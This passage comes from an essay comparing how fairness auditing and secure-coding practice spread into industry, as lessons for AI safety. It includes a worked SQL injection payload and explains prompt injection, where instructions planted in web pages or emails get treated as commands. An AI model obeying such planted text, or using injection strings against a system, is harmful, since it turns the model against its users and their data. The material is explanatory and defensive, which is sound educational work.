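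*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed why ProPublica's and Northpointe's claims were both true. ProPublica had compared false positive rates, the share of non-reoffenders whom the program rated high risk. Northpointe had compared predictive values, the share of high-risk ratings that were correct. An imaginary program that gives a high-risk rating to 60 per cent of reoffenders in each of two groups shows how one of these measures can be equal across groups while the other is not.

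| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Rated high risk | 40 | 16 |
| Rated high risk and reoffend | 30 (75% of 40) | 12 (75% of 16) |
| Rated high risk but don't reoffend | 10 (20% of 50) | 4 (5% of 80) |

The predictive value is 75 per cent in both groups, but the false positive rate is four times as high in group A. The developer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent by wrongly rating 12 more of its members high risk, but then only 12 of the group's 28 high-risk ratings, or 43 per cent, would be right. The developer could also lower group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent and keep the predictive value at 75 per cent, but the program would then identify only 15 per cent of group A's reoffenders.

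The general relationship is:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR is the false positive rate, p the group's base rate (the share who reoffend), PPV the predictive value, and FNR the share of reoffenders the program misses. In the Florida data that ProPublica used, the base rates were 51 per cent for Black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. Even if the predictive values and the shares of missed reoffenders were equal, the false positive rate would still be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was larger, mainly because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

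A difference in error rates can become a difference in punishment. In the imaginary example, if a high-risk rating adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A who would not have reoffended serve on average 1.8 months longer than their counterparts in group B (12 months × the 0.15 difference in error rates).

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that express a probability. They considered scores that are equally reliable for two groups and whose average among reoffenders, and among non-reoffenders, is the same in both groups. Scores can meet all these conditions only if the groups have the same base rate of reoffending or the program predicts perfectly. Even approximately meeting them requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction. The base rates may be misleading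 because the data record arrests, and police may arrest one group more often for the same conduct.

Much like the limit on pixel changes in robustness research, the dispute gave mathematically minded fairness researchers a precise problem. It also gave them a public dataset, and at least three groups worked out versions of the conflict at about the same time. The dispute did much less to change COMPAS. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges keep considering its scores, provided they received a written warning about the program's limitations.

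The mathematics also complicates any norm that developers should make their systems fair. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that critics can find natural grounds to call almost any risk score biased. A company can likewise choose whichever measure its product passes. Reviewers and customers can hold the company to account only after somebody has decided which errors matter most for that use of the product. Chouldechova stresses that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one.

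### Naming companies in public

*Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), presented at the new conference, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about darker-skinned women up to 34.7 per cent of the time and about lighter-skinned men at most 0.8 per cent of the time. In two existing sets of test photographs, about 80 and 86 per cent of the people were lighter-skinned, so a developer who relied on those sets could easily miss the problem. If a group makes up 5 per cent of a test set, a 35 per cent error rate for that group adds less than 2 percentage points to the overall error rate.

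Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced dataset from photographs of members of parliament. They sent their results to Microsoft, IBM and Megvii, the maker of Face++, in December 2017, two months before naming the companies publicly. Security researchers commonly give companies this kind of advance notice of a flaw.

*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each program's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

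| Company | Named in the first study | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 |

IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two took about 190 days. Microsoft and IBM both referred to the study when they announced their updates, so the study probably at least sped up the work.

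The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is weaker than it looks, because nobody had tested their programs in 2017. Either company's program could have improved a lot and still had a large gap in 2018. An earlier test of all five programs and a random choice of which companies to name would have given Raji and Buolamwini a much better estimate of the effect of naming.

The named companies also had a commercial reason to act. Their fairer products were more accurate overall, with error rates falling by 5.7 to 8.3 percentage points. The gains seem to have come largely from more varied training data, whereas robust training in Mądry's experiments made image classifiers less accurate on ordinary photographs. A company that had to give up accuracy or revenue might have responded more slowly.

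The improvements were also narrow. They were measured on gender classification, and progress on that task does not guarantee progress on face matching. In 2019 the US standards institute NIST examined 189 face recognition programs. When judging whether two photographs showed the same person, many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white ones. On its own version of the gender classification test, IBM reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only the answers its program gave with at least 99 per cent confidence.

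Collecting more varied data created a new problem when IBM assembled its Diversity in Faces dataset from Flickr photographs without the consent of the people in them. In June 2020, during protests over police violence, IBM left the face recognition market, and Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales to the police. Campaigners had used evidence that researchers published more than two years earlier, but the companies acted only when the protests made the sales a public issue.

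### What developers write in model cards

Margaret Mitchell, Gebru and colleagues proposed a way to make such testing routine in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, which they presented at the conference in January 2019. A model card is a short document published with a model. It describes the model's intended uses, training data and limitations, and reports test results broken down by groups such as sex, age and skin type. A developer who followed the proposal would run a test like the one in *Gender Shades* before release and publish the results.

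Model cards spread widely. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In October 2022, 32,111 of the site's 74,970 models, or 43 per cent, had a card, and these models accounted for 90.5 per cent of downloads.

What they could read varied a lot. Liang and colleagues used keywords to find which sections each card contained.

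| Section | All cards | The 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained the model, which helps other people reuse it, but much less often described where it fails. Even when a card had an evaluation section, the results tended to be averages over a whole test set, which can hide gaps like the one Buolamwini and Gebru found. Over time the share of cards with a training section rose, while the shares with most other sections fell, perhaps because less experienced developers were joining the site.

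The environmental section is an exception. Few cards had one, but the share that did was rising. About 85 per cent of these sections matched text that an automatic model-building tool had inserted, so those developers disclosed their carbon emissions without having to decide to do so.

Developers may also get more downloads by writing a card. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. Weekly downloads of these models then rose moderately compared with those of 92 similar models. This gives developers a reason to write a card, as citations give researchers a reason to share code, but the experiment did not test whether a frank section on limitations attracts users or puts them off.

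*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) found a similar preference for technical detail in 100 newer cards. More than 90 per cent covered the model's design and how its developers had measured performance, while over 80 per cent had nothing on interpretability. The two studies chose and coded their cards differently, so the much higher figure for evaluation doesn't show that developers have improved since 2022.

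### Staff who want to act but can't

Developers might skip these sections because they don't care about fairness or because their employers give them no time or data. Three studies of company staff suggest that the lack of time or data is an obstacle even for those who care about fairness.

For *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues interviewed 35 practitioners and surveyed another 267. Academic researchers had concentrated on algorithms that correct for bias, but many product teams wanted help with collecting better data. Some couldn't check whether their product worked equally well for different groups because they had no record of which groups their users belonged to. Teams often learned of a problem from a customer's complaint or a news story after the product's release.

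For *Where Responsible AI Meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues asked 26 practitioners how their companies handled responsible AI. Much of the work began as a reaction to outside pressure and depended on individuals who volunteered for it. They often got no credit for it in performance reviews, and companies had no agreed way to measure its success.

In *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Sanna Ali, Angèle Christin and colleagues studied technology workers whose job was to bring ethics into products. These workers had to persuade one product team after another, usually while the team was rushing to launch. Managers rewarded staff for meeting numerical targets, which ethical improvements rarely affected. Frequent reorganisations also broke up working relationships, so the ethics workers had to start persuading people again. Raising objections was personally risky, especially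 for people from marginalised groups.

Most of the people interviewed cared about fairness, and executives might explain the same decisions differently. Still, similar complaints came up in all three studies, which interviewed different people over several years. Better courses on fairness would have done little for the specialists in these studies, who already knew what they wanted to change, though teaching their colleagues might have helped more. The Ali study is fairly direct evidence that fairness testing had not become a norm among ordinary practitioners at those companies, because specialists would not have had to persuade each team separately if teams already expected to test their products on different groups.

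### A law that required audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, requires yearly audits of AI software that scores or selects candidates for jobs and promotions. Employers that use such software must hire an independent auditor to compare its results by sex and race. They must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the software.

Auditors calculate an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. The city's law requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

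For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers for the documents the law requires and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The researchers explain that nobody outside the companies can know how many of the others broke the law, because it applies only if an employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can use identical software and only one of them need an audit, depending on how they describe their own decisions.

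Employers also have a reason not to publish an unfavorable audit, because it gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue. The fine for withholding it is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year for a single continuing one, while a discrimination case can cost far more.

Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, spent hundreds of hours looking for every audit published up to early November 2024 and found 116. These audits covered about 2 per cent of the 500 largest American companies, though an industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants. Not all such software falls under the law, so the gap doesn't show how many companies evaded it.

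The audits that did appear could be misleading. The earlier study had found that 96 per cent of published impact ratios were above 0.8, which might mean that the software is fair or that employers with worse results kept them private. Many applicants also never state their sex or race. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women are selected, giving women a ratio of 0.9. If another 50 women did not state their sex and only 10 of them were selected, the true ratio is (55/150)/0.5 = 0.73. Gerchick and colleagues show that such missing data could often hide a ratio below 0.8.

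The city did little to enforce the law. Its Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) told the city council that it had received few complaints and was taking an "education-first approach". In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, judged the enforcement "ineffective". According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), DCWP had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same set. Seventy-five per cent of the staff's test calls to the city's helpline about hiring software never reached the department.

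Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes companies that avoided AI hiring software even though nobody was enforcing the law. This helps candidates only if the recruiters who read their applications instead are less biased than the software, and the law doesn't require audits of recruiters.

### Cuts and new rules since 2020

Meanwhile, companies had been cutting the teams that might have done such checks voluntarily. Gebru left Google in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper. She says the company fired her, and Google says it accepted her resignation. Google dismissed Mitchell two months later. Twitter cut its machine learning ethics team in late 2022, Microsoft cut its ethics and society team in early 2023, and Meta broke up its responsible AI team later that year. Some staff moved to other groups, and companies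 seldom publish how many people work on fairness, so it is hard to say how much of the work continued into 2025 and 2026.

The American government then withdrew much of its support. In March 2025 *Wired* reported that NIST had removed "AI fairness", "AI safety" and "responsible AI" from the skills it expected of outside researchers working with its AI Safety Institute. In April President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning practices that disadvantage a group whether or not anyone intended it. Impact ratios test for this. National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* reports that in December the Justice Department ended liability for disparate impact for organisations that receive federal money. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission also removed its guidance on AI, but the law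 against discrimination at work still covers automated decisions, according to Legal 500's *State And Local Laws Protecting Workers In The Age Of AI* (2026).

Several states did the opposite. In the same month as the Justice Department's rule, New York State wrote disparate impact into its human rights law, so an employer whose published audit shows a large difference may now face a stronger claim under state law. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that since January 2026 Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, including by using postcodes as a proxy for race. Connecticut has also passed a law covering automated employment decisions, and California's regulators have increased their scrutiny of hiring software, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial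 Bias* (2026).

New York City may also become stricter. DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) tells businesses to expect more aggressive enforcement under the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, who came from the Federal Trade Commission. That advice is about all of the department's work, so it is only weak evidence that hiring software will get more attention.

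### Norms, exposure and law compared

The strongest evidence that fairness research changed deployed products comes from public exposure. The first new face classifier appeared within months of the researchers' notice, and less than four years after the first FAT/ML workshop. Robustness research took about nine years to reach a comparable point at frontier labs. But a face classifier is only one product, and anyone can measure its error from outside. Researchers can't run the same test on a hiring program when they have no access to it and no record of the applicants.

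Norms played a less direct part. Fairness researchers created the group that could carry out the audit, the conference that published it and an audience that took it seriously, all before the companies changed anything. Field-building can affect practice by producing credible critics, even if engineers inside companies expect nothing new of one another. Model cards are the best example of a practice that spread without a law, but Hugging Face's guidelines and templates helped, and the parts closest to the original purpose spread least.

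Local Law 144 is a poor test of what law can do, because employers largely decided for themselves whether it applied and the city barely checked. The shortage of published audits is still evidence against a strong existing fairness norm among employers. If companies had expected audits of one another, more would probably have published one voluntarily, as many machine learning authors released code that NeurIPS did not require. The threat of lawsuits weakens this evidence, since an employer could have tested its software carefully and kept the results private on its lawyers' advice.

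Company structure determined whether the other influences affected a product. The specialists in the Ali study had knowledge, motivation and a job title, but product managers controlled the launch date. An outside audit could change those managers' priorities by putting the company's reputation at risk, while the specialists usually had no comparable threat to make.

Changes in American policy since 2025 make it possible to separate the effect of norms from that of legal pressure. Employers in states without their own rules now face less federal pressure over disparate impact than they did in 2024. If they keep paying for bias audits, the reason is probably a norm or a commercial motive. Auditing firms know how many of these clients they have kept, but they don't have to publish the figures.

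## How secure coding spread through software engineering

Security specialists have been trying to influence ordinary engineers for about fifty years, whereas robustness and fairness researchers have had little more than a decade. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder published eight design principles for protecting information in computers. One was "fail-safe defaults", under which a system refuses access unless somebody has granted it. Almost half a century later, IT-ISAC, an association of American technology companies, still cited that principle in its advice to the US government.

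### From the Morris worm to "secure by design"

In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a worm, a program that copied itself from one computer to another. It disabled thousands of machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time. One way it broke in was through a buffer overflow. A buffer is a fixed-size stretch of memory. If a program copies in more text than the buffer can hold, the excess overwrites the memory that follows, and an attacker who chooses the excess carefully can make the computer run it as instructions. *How Secure are our Computer Systems Courses?* (Almansoori, Lam and colleagues, 2020) describes the worm as the first well-known attack of this kind. A programmer can prevent a buffer overflow by checking the length of the text before copying it.

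Microsoft made security a company-wide priority only in January 2002, after two worms, Code Red and Nimda, had spread through its server software. Bill Gates told all staff in a memo on "Trustworthy Computing" to choose security whenever it conflicted with adding features. The company then stopped most work on Windows for about two months while its engineers took security training and searched their code for flaws. In 2004 it began requiring a fuller procedure, the Security Development Lifecycle, in which teams consider possible attacks while designing a product and must pass a security review before releasing it. Microsoft also banned new uses of strcpy, a function in the C programming language that copies text without checking whether it fits.

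Gates could order these changes because everyone involved worked for him. OWASP, a non-profit founded in 2001 and run largely by volunteers, had no such authority. It published its first Top Ten list of security risks in web applications in 2003, and the list became influential when others adopted it. The payment card industry, for example, referred to OWASP's guidance in the security standard it imposes on businesses handling card data. In 2009 MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues software flaws for the US government, helped launch a similar list, the CWE (Common Weakness Enumeration) Top 25.

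The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began its Secure by Design campaign in 2023. *We Must Consider Software Developers a Key Part of the Cybersecurity Workforce* (Cable, 2024) describes the policy behind the campaign as moving responsibility for security from individuals and small businesses to the companies that make the technology. CISA wants those companies to eliminate whole classes of error, so that their customers have fewer flaws to patch. It recommends the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* as a guide to which classes matter most.

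Training and procedure did not eliminate the kind of error the Morris worm exploited. In 2019 the Microsoft engineer Matt Miller reported that about 70 per cent of the flaws the company fixed each year were memory-safety flaws, which include buffer overflows, and that this share had hardly changed since 2006. After fifteen years of compulsory procedure, memory errors were still the company's largest security problem, although Microsoft may have reduced every kind of flaw at a similar rate.

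### An error with a one-line fix

SQL injection has been public knowledge since 1998, and it is easier to follow than a buffer overflow. SQL is the language in which programs send requests to a database. Taylor and Sakharkar (2019), in *');DROP TABLE textbooks;--*, give the example of a website that builds its request by joining pieces of text, including whatever the visitor has typed as a name and password:

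`SELECT * FROM usertable WHERE username="alice" AND password="rabbit";`

This asks for the record of a user called alice whose password is rabbit. A visitor who doesn't know the password can type `x" OR "1"="1` instead, and the request becomes:

`SELECT * FROM usertable WHERE username="alice" AND password="x" OR "1"="1";`

The quotation mark after x ends the password early, so the database reads the rest as part of the command. Since "1"="1" is always true, the condition holds for every row, and the database returns every user's record.

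To fix this, the programmer writes a parameterized query:

`SELECT * FROM usertable WHERE username=@user AND password=@pass;`

The database works out the structure of the command before filling in the two values, so it treats whatever the visitor typed as a password to look up, never as a command. Filtering out suspicious characters is a weaker defence, because nobody can list every dangerous input.

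The fix takes a programmer almost no effort, yet the error is still common. In 2023 a criminal group used SQL injection in MOVEit, a file-transfer program, to steal data from more than 2,000 organisations. The table tracks the error across selected editions of the two lists, ending with the newest of each.

| Year | Injection in the OWASP Top Ten | SQL injection in the CWE Top 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 6th | No list yet |
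| 2010 | 1st | 2nd |
| 2017 | 1st | No edition that year |
| 2021 | 3rd | 6th |
| 2025 | 5th | 2nd |

Between 2021 and 2025, injection fell two places in OWASP's list, along with the risks ranked on either side of it, according to CPO Magazine. In MITRE's list, SQL injection rose from sixth in 2021 to third in 2024 and second in the *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025). The lists measure different things. OWASP's injection category covers 38 kinds of weakness and since 2021 has included cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants code in a web page. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026) notes that OWASP's categories have grown broader over the years, with 12 additions and only 7 removals, which makes ranks hard to compare across editions.

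A rank is also weak evidence of how often programmers make a mistake. Injection could have fallen from third to fifth because other risks grew, and OSS Malta's *The OWASP Foundation Unveils The 2025 Top 10 List* notes that it still accounts for more published flaws than any other category. MITRE based its 2025 list on 39,080 published flaws, a total that depends on how much software exists and how hard people search it. Neither list gives the number of errors per program, which is needed to judge whether programmers have become more careful.

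The lists are better evidence that old errors persist. In a mailing list post, Joe (2025) counted five weaknesses that had been on the CWE list since 2009, including SQL injection and cross-site scripting. Writing past the end of a buffer, much as Morris did, ranked fifth in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *MITRE Releases 2025 List of Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Vulnerabilities*.

### What computer science students learn about security

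Programmers can't avoid security errors they have never heard of, and many leading universities don't make sure that their students learn about them. Dark Reading reported in 2016 that the security company CloudPassage had found that only one of the top 36 American computer science programmes required a security course. Jack Cable did a similar count as a student and again as an adviser at CISA, and both times he found that 23 of the top 24 universities had no such requirement.

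Less selective universities may do better. American computing programmes that want accreditation have had to cover security since 2019. In *The State of the Practice Integrating Security in ABET Accredited Computer Science*, Schilling (2025) checked the catalogues of 81 accredited programmes and found that 43 per cent required a security course and 19 per cent covered the subject within other courses. The remaining 38 per cent documented no coverage, though some of those may teach it anyway, since catalogues go out of date and lecturers add material. The accreditation rule requires "substantial coverage" of algorithms but only the "principles and practices" of security, so a department can comply with a few lectures.

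Textbooks sometimes teach insecure code. Taylor and Sakharkar examined seven database textbooks used at the top 50 American departments. Five never mentioned SQL injection, and two contained example code that was vulnerable to it. One of these two printed an unsafe query followed by a safe one in the same listing, but didn't explain which was which until two pages later.

Most of the books did show parameterized queries, including all five that explained how to use a database from another programming language. But readers could learn the right technique without learning that it prevents SQL injection, and they would then have no reason to object to an online tutorial that builds queries by joining pieces of text.

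Almansoori and colleagues found the same problem in courses on how computers run programs. They collected more than 760,000 lines of C and C++ code written by lecturers and 253 students at 16 of the top 20 American programmes. Students often used strcpy and other unsafe functions, and tended to use the ones their lecturers used. Lecturers may have a sound reason for using these functions, since beginners have enough to learn without worrying about attackers, but they usually leave security to a later course that many students never take. *Textbook Underflow* (Almansoori 2021) also found that many textbooks for these courses use unsafe functions without a warning.

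A student could graduate in 2020 having practised using a function that Microsoft had banned from its new code more than a decade earlier. According to Cable, universities have little incentive to teach security because employers have not made it a main criterion for hiring developers. Many lecturers also trained under the same curriculum and know little about security themselves.

### Developers who had to be asked

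A team at the University of Bonn tested how programmers store passwords when nobody mentions security. A secure website puts each password through a hash function, which is easy to compute but very hard to reverse, and stores only the result. It first adds a random "salt" to each password, so that two people with the same password get different results and a thief can't look the results up in a ready-made table.

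*Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?* (Naiakshina, Danilova et al., 2017) reported an experiment with 20 computer science students, and *Deception Task Design in Developer Password Studies* (Naiakshina, Danilova et al., 2018) extended it to 40. Each student had a day to build the registration page of a social network. The researchers asked a randomly chosen half to store the passwords securely and told the rest that the study was about how easy some programming tools were to use.

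Twelve of the 20 students who were asked for security stored the passwords with at least some protection. None of the 20 who weren't asked did, and only two tried. Eight students in this second group later said they hadn't known that hashing and salting mattered. Another eight left security out because it wasn't part of the task or because they wanted to get the program working first, or gave no reason. Lack of knowledge therefore explains only part of the result.

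The students had taken between zero and four security courses, and the number made no significant difference to the result. But with only 40 people, the experiment could easily have missed a real benefit.

Many of the students who stored passwords insecurely said they would have taken more care for a real company, so for the next experiment the researchers hired 43 freelancers online while posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) report in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* that 13 of the 21 freelancers who were asked for security delivered it in their first version, compared with 4 of the 22 who weren't asked. The test was lenient, as five of the 13 successes used unsalted MD5, an outdated hash function. Eight freelancers at some point submitted Base64, which only rewrites the password in a different alphabet that anyone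 can decode in seconds.

Freelancers who first submitted an insecure version typically needed only about three hours to add security when the researchers asked for it, and one wanted an extra €20. The freelancers' accounts of their own habits were unreliable. Of the 30 who said they stored passwords securely without being told to, 14 had first submitted an insecure version.

The last group was 36 developers employed by companies. Naiakshina (2020), in *Don't Blame Developers!*, reports that they did significantly better than the students but that an explicit request still made a significant difference. *Do this! Do that!, And nothing will happen* (2021), another study of password storage, supports this finding. It found that 38 per cent of developers remembered to hash the passwords and 14 per cent to salt them. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), code reviewers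 were also significantly more likely to find a security flaw when the researchers had told them to look for one.

People follow a norm without being asked, so the groups who weren't asked to store passwords securely come close to a direct test of whether the norm existed. Among students and freelancers it barely did, decades after specialists had settled how to store passwords. Adding one sentence to the instructions raised the success rate by 60 percentage points among students and by about 44 among freelancers, which suggests a simple remedy. PLOS ONE's checklist on animal research achieved far less, but researchers received it after finishing their experiments, whereas the programmers received their instruction before they wrote any code. The remedy still depends on someone knowing enough to ask for secure storage, and a client who has never heard of hashing won't ask for it.

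### Defaults that don't depend on memory

Secure defaults remove the need to ask programmers for security. In the Bonn experiments, an optional protection helped only the students who were already trying to be secure. Half of the students worked with Spring, a set of ready-made components that can store passwords safely if the programmer switches that feature on. None of the ten Spring users who weren't asked for security switched it on. Seven of the ten who were asked stored passwords securely, and those who used the feature got nearly the highest possible score.

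Matthew Finifter and David Wagner had found the same contrast among professionals. They searched for flaws in nine versions of one web application, which teams had written in three programming languages for a 2007 contest. According to Naiakshina and colleagues' summary, the choice of language made no difference to security, but protections that the teams' tools applied automatically were effective. The teams almost never used the password-storage support, which they had to turn on themselves.

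Widely used web frameworks such as Django and Ruby on Rails now apply the fix for SQL injection automatically. When a programmer requests a record through an ordinary function, the framework writes the parameterized query. This protects even programmers who have never heard of SQL injection, unless they bypass the framework and write the query by hand. Plenty of older code still contains handwritten queries, which is one reason SQL injection can remain near the top of a list of security errors long after it stopped being a risk in most new projects.

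The best figures on a secure default come from Android, Google's operating system for phones. Google's programmers wrote most of its core in C and C++, which rely on the programmer to avoid memory errors. Since 2021 they have also been able to use Rust, a language whose compiler rejects most code that could cause such errors. The Hacker News (2025) reports that memory-safety flaws in Android fell from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024. Their share of all Android's security flaws fell from 76 to 24 per cent over about the same period, according to *Google's Shift to Rust Programming Cuts Android Memory Vulnerabilities by 52%*. In *Rust in Android*, Vander Stoep (2025) puts the share for 2025 below 20 per cent.

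The number of these flaws also fell by more than three-quarters, so their share did not shrink simply because other flaws became more common. Google achieved this without rewriting most of its old code. It concentrated on new code, where it expected prevention to bring results fastest. In 2025 its programmers added slightly more Rust than C++ to Android, after subtracting deletions.

Vander Stoep also compares Rust directly with C and C++. Google has found one potential memory-safety flaw in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 flaws per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Google's C and C++ code. An estimate based on a single flaw is very uncertain. If chance kept the number low, the true rate might be about 1.1 per million lines, still roughly 900 times lower than for C and C++. The Rust code is also newer, so people have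 had less time to find its flaws, and Google is assessing its own decision, but neither problem could plausibly explain a difference this large.

Google's programmers gained from the change too. Rust changes needed about 20 per cent fewer revisions than C++ changes of similar size and spent about 25 per cent less time in review. Google withdrew medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ ones. Nobody assigned the work at random, so teams may have chosen Rust for tasks that suited it. Still, programmers who see these benefits have a reason to switch besides security, just as higher yields gave Iowa's farmers a reason to plant hybrid corn.

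Programmers still need some teaching even with a safe default. About 4 per cent of Android's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where programmers can do things that the compiler can't check. Google is preparing a training module on how to write these sections. Teaching this is a much smaller task than teaching every programmer to avoid memory errors everywhere.

### What norms contributed

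Android became safer without every programmer adopting a norm of secure coding. Someone who writes Rust because the team uses it will avoid memory errors even if they don't care about attackers. The Bonn results suggest that many programmers would not have avoided such errors out of habit, so relying on changing everyone's habits would probably have taken longer.

Safer tools still depended on people who wanted them, built them and persuaded employers to pay for them. Memory-safe languages are older than C, but for decades they were too slow or gave too little control for the core of an operating system. Rust began as a personal project of Graydon Hoare, a programmer at Mozilla. Mozilla began sponsoring it in 2009, partly because memory errors constantly caused security flaws in its web browser. By then, specialists at Google and Microsoft had spent years classifying flaws by their cause.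 Their records gave them an argument for changing languages, and managers could check it.

Security specialists had a strong norm of their own, and courses, conferences and volunteer groups such as OWASP helped form their community. They influenced ordinary programmers mostly through tools and company rules. A safety course could have the same indirect effect through a few of its graduates.

Attacks also drove much of the change. Microsoft acted within months of the Code Red and Nimda worms, not when researchers first explained buffer overflows, as we would expect if norms follow incentives. But companies had a strong financial reason to avoid memory errors long before Rust existed, and for most of that time they could only patch the flaws and make them harder to exploit. They wanted better tools, but a community of specialists had to invent them. Nobody has compared companies that faced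 similar attacks but had weaker security communities, so it is hard to say how much later the tools would have come without such a community.

### Where the comparison with AI safety fails

Security specialists can usually trace a flaw to particular lines of code. They give it an identifying number, publish a correction and add it to a total. Google used such totals to show that Rust worked. When a language model deceives a user, there is no faulty line to find. The behaviour comes from billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and developers who train it away in one situation may not know whether it remains in others. Public databases of AI incidents contain only what people happened to notice and report. A company that changed its training methods would struggle to produce a count of flaws by cause like Android's.

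Many AI safety problems also have no known fix to teach. Prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in web pages or emails, closely resembles SQL injection. In both attacks, a system treats data as a command. A parameterized query prevents SQL injection by keeping the two apart. Current language models receive instructions and data as a single stream of text, and no technique yet separates them as reliably. A lecturer can therefore only explain the danger of prompt injection and suggest ways to limit the damage.

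Machine learning can copy secure coding fairly directly where a fix exists. For example, files in an older format for storing models could run hidden code on the computer of anyone who opened them. In 2025, PyTorch's maintainers changed its default so that it refuses to load such code unless the user overrides the setting. However, both the flaw and the fix were ordinary software matters that had little to do with how a model behaves.

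Security specialists have also been able to learn what to fix from failures, because criminals attack real systems every day and most of the damage is recoverable. Even with this feedback, Microsoft's memo came 13 years after the Morris worm, and Google began using Rust in Android 19 years after the memo. Anyone worried about an AI catastrophe can't plan to learn from a long series of catastrophes.

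The comparison may be too pessimistic in one respect. Secure coding had to reach millions of programmers at a vast number of companies, and many of them maintained old code that nobody wanted to pay to replace. Only a few labs train frontier models, and they replace those models often. If researchers found a training method that cost little and prevented a serious failure as reliably as Rust prevents memory errors, those few labs could put it into most of the models people use.

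## Whether safety ideas keep their content as they spread

Few ideas in AI safety come in a fixed form like a parameterized query, which protects a database even if the programmer has never heard of SQL injection. People can therefore keep an idea's name while changing what it refers to. Critics have complained of this for years, calling it dilution or safety-washing, but they mostly had to argue from examples. In 2024, researchers led by the Center for AI Safety found a way to measure part of the problem.

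### Checking safety benchmarks against capabilities

In *Safetywashing* (2024), which shares its title with Scholl's essay, Ren, Basart and colleagues asked whether models score higher on safety benchmarks simply because they are more capable. If so, a company can train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as progress on safety.

The researchers took 26 chat models and 12 standard tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They rescaled the scores on each test to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then found the weighted sum of the 12 that differs most from model to model, which statisticians call the first principal component. This gives each model a single capability score:

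C = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + w₁₂z₁₂

Here z is the model's rescaled score on a test and w is the weight of that test. The component accounted for 70.8 per cent of the variation in scores on the 12 tests. Model scores on the component ranged from −7.56 for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to 4.85 for the much larger Mixtral 8x22B.

Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation:

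ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

In this formula, n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 on safety. The two ranks differ by one place for four of the models, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8, or 80 per cent. The researchers also repeated the comparison using the computing power used in training for the 21 models where they could estimate it.

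| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability | Correlation with compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% | 34.2% |
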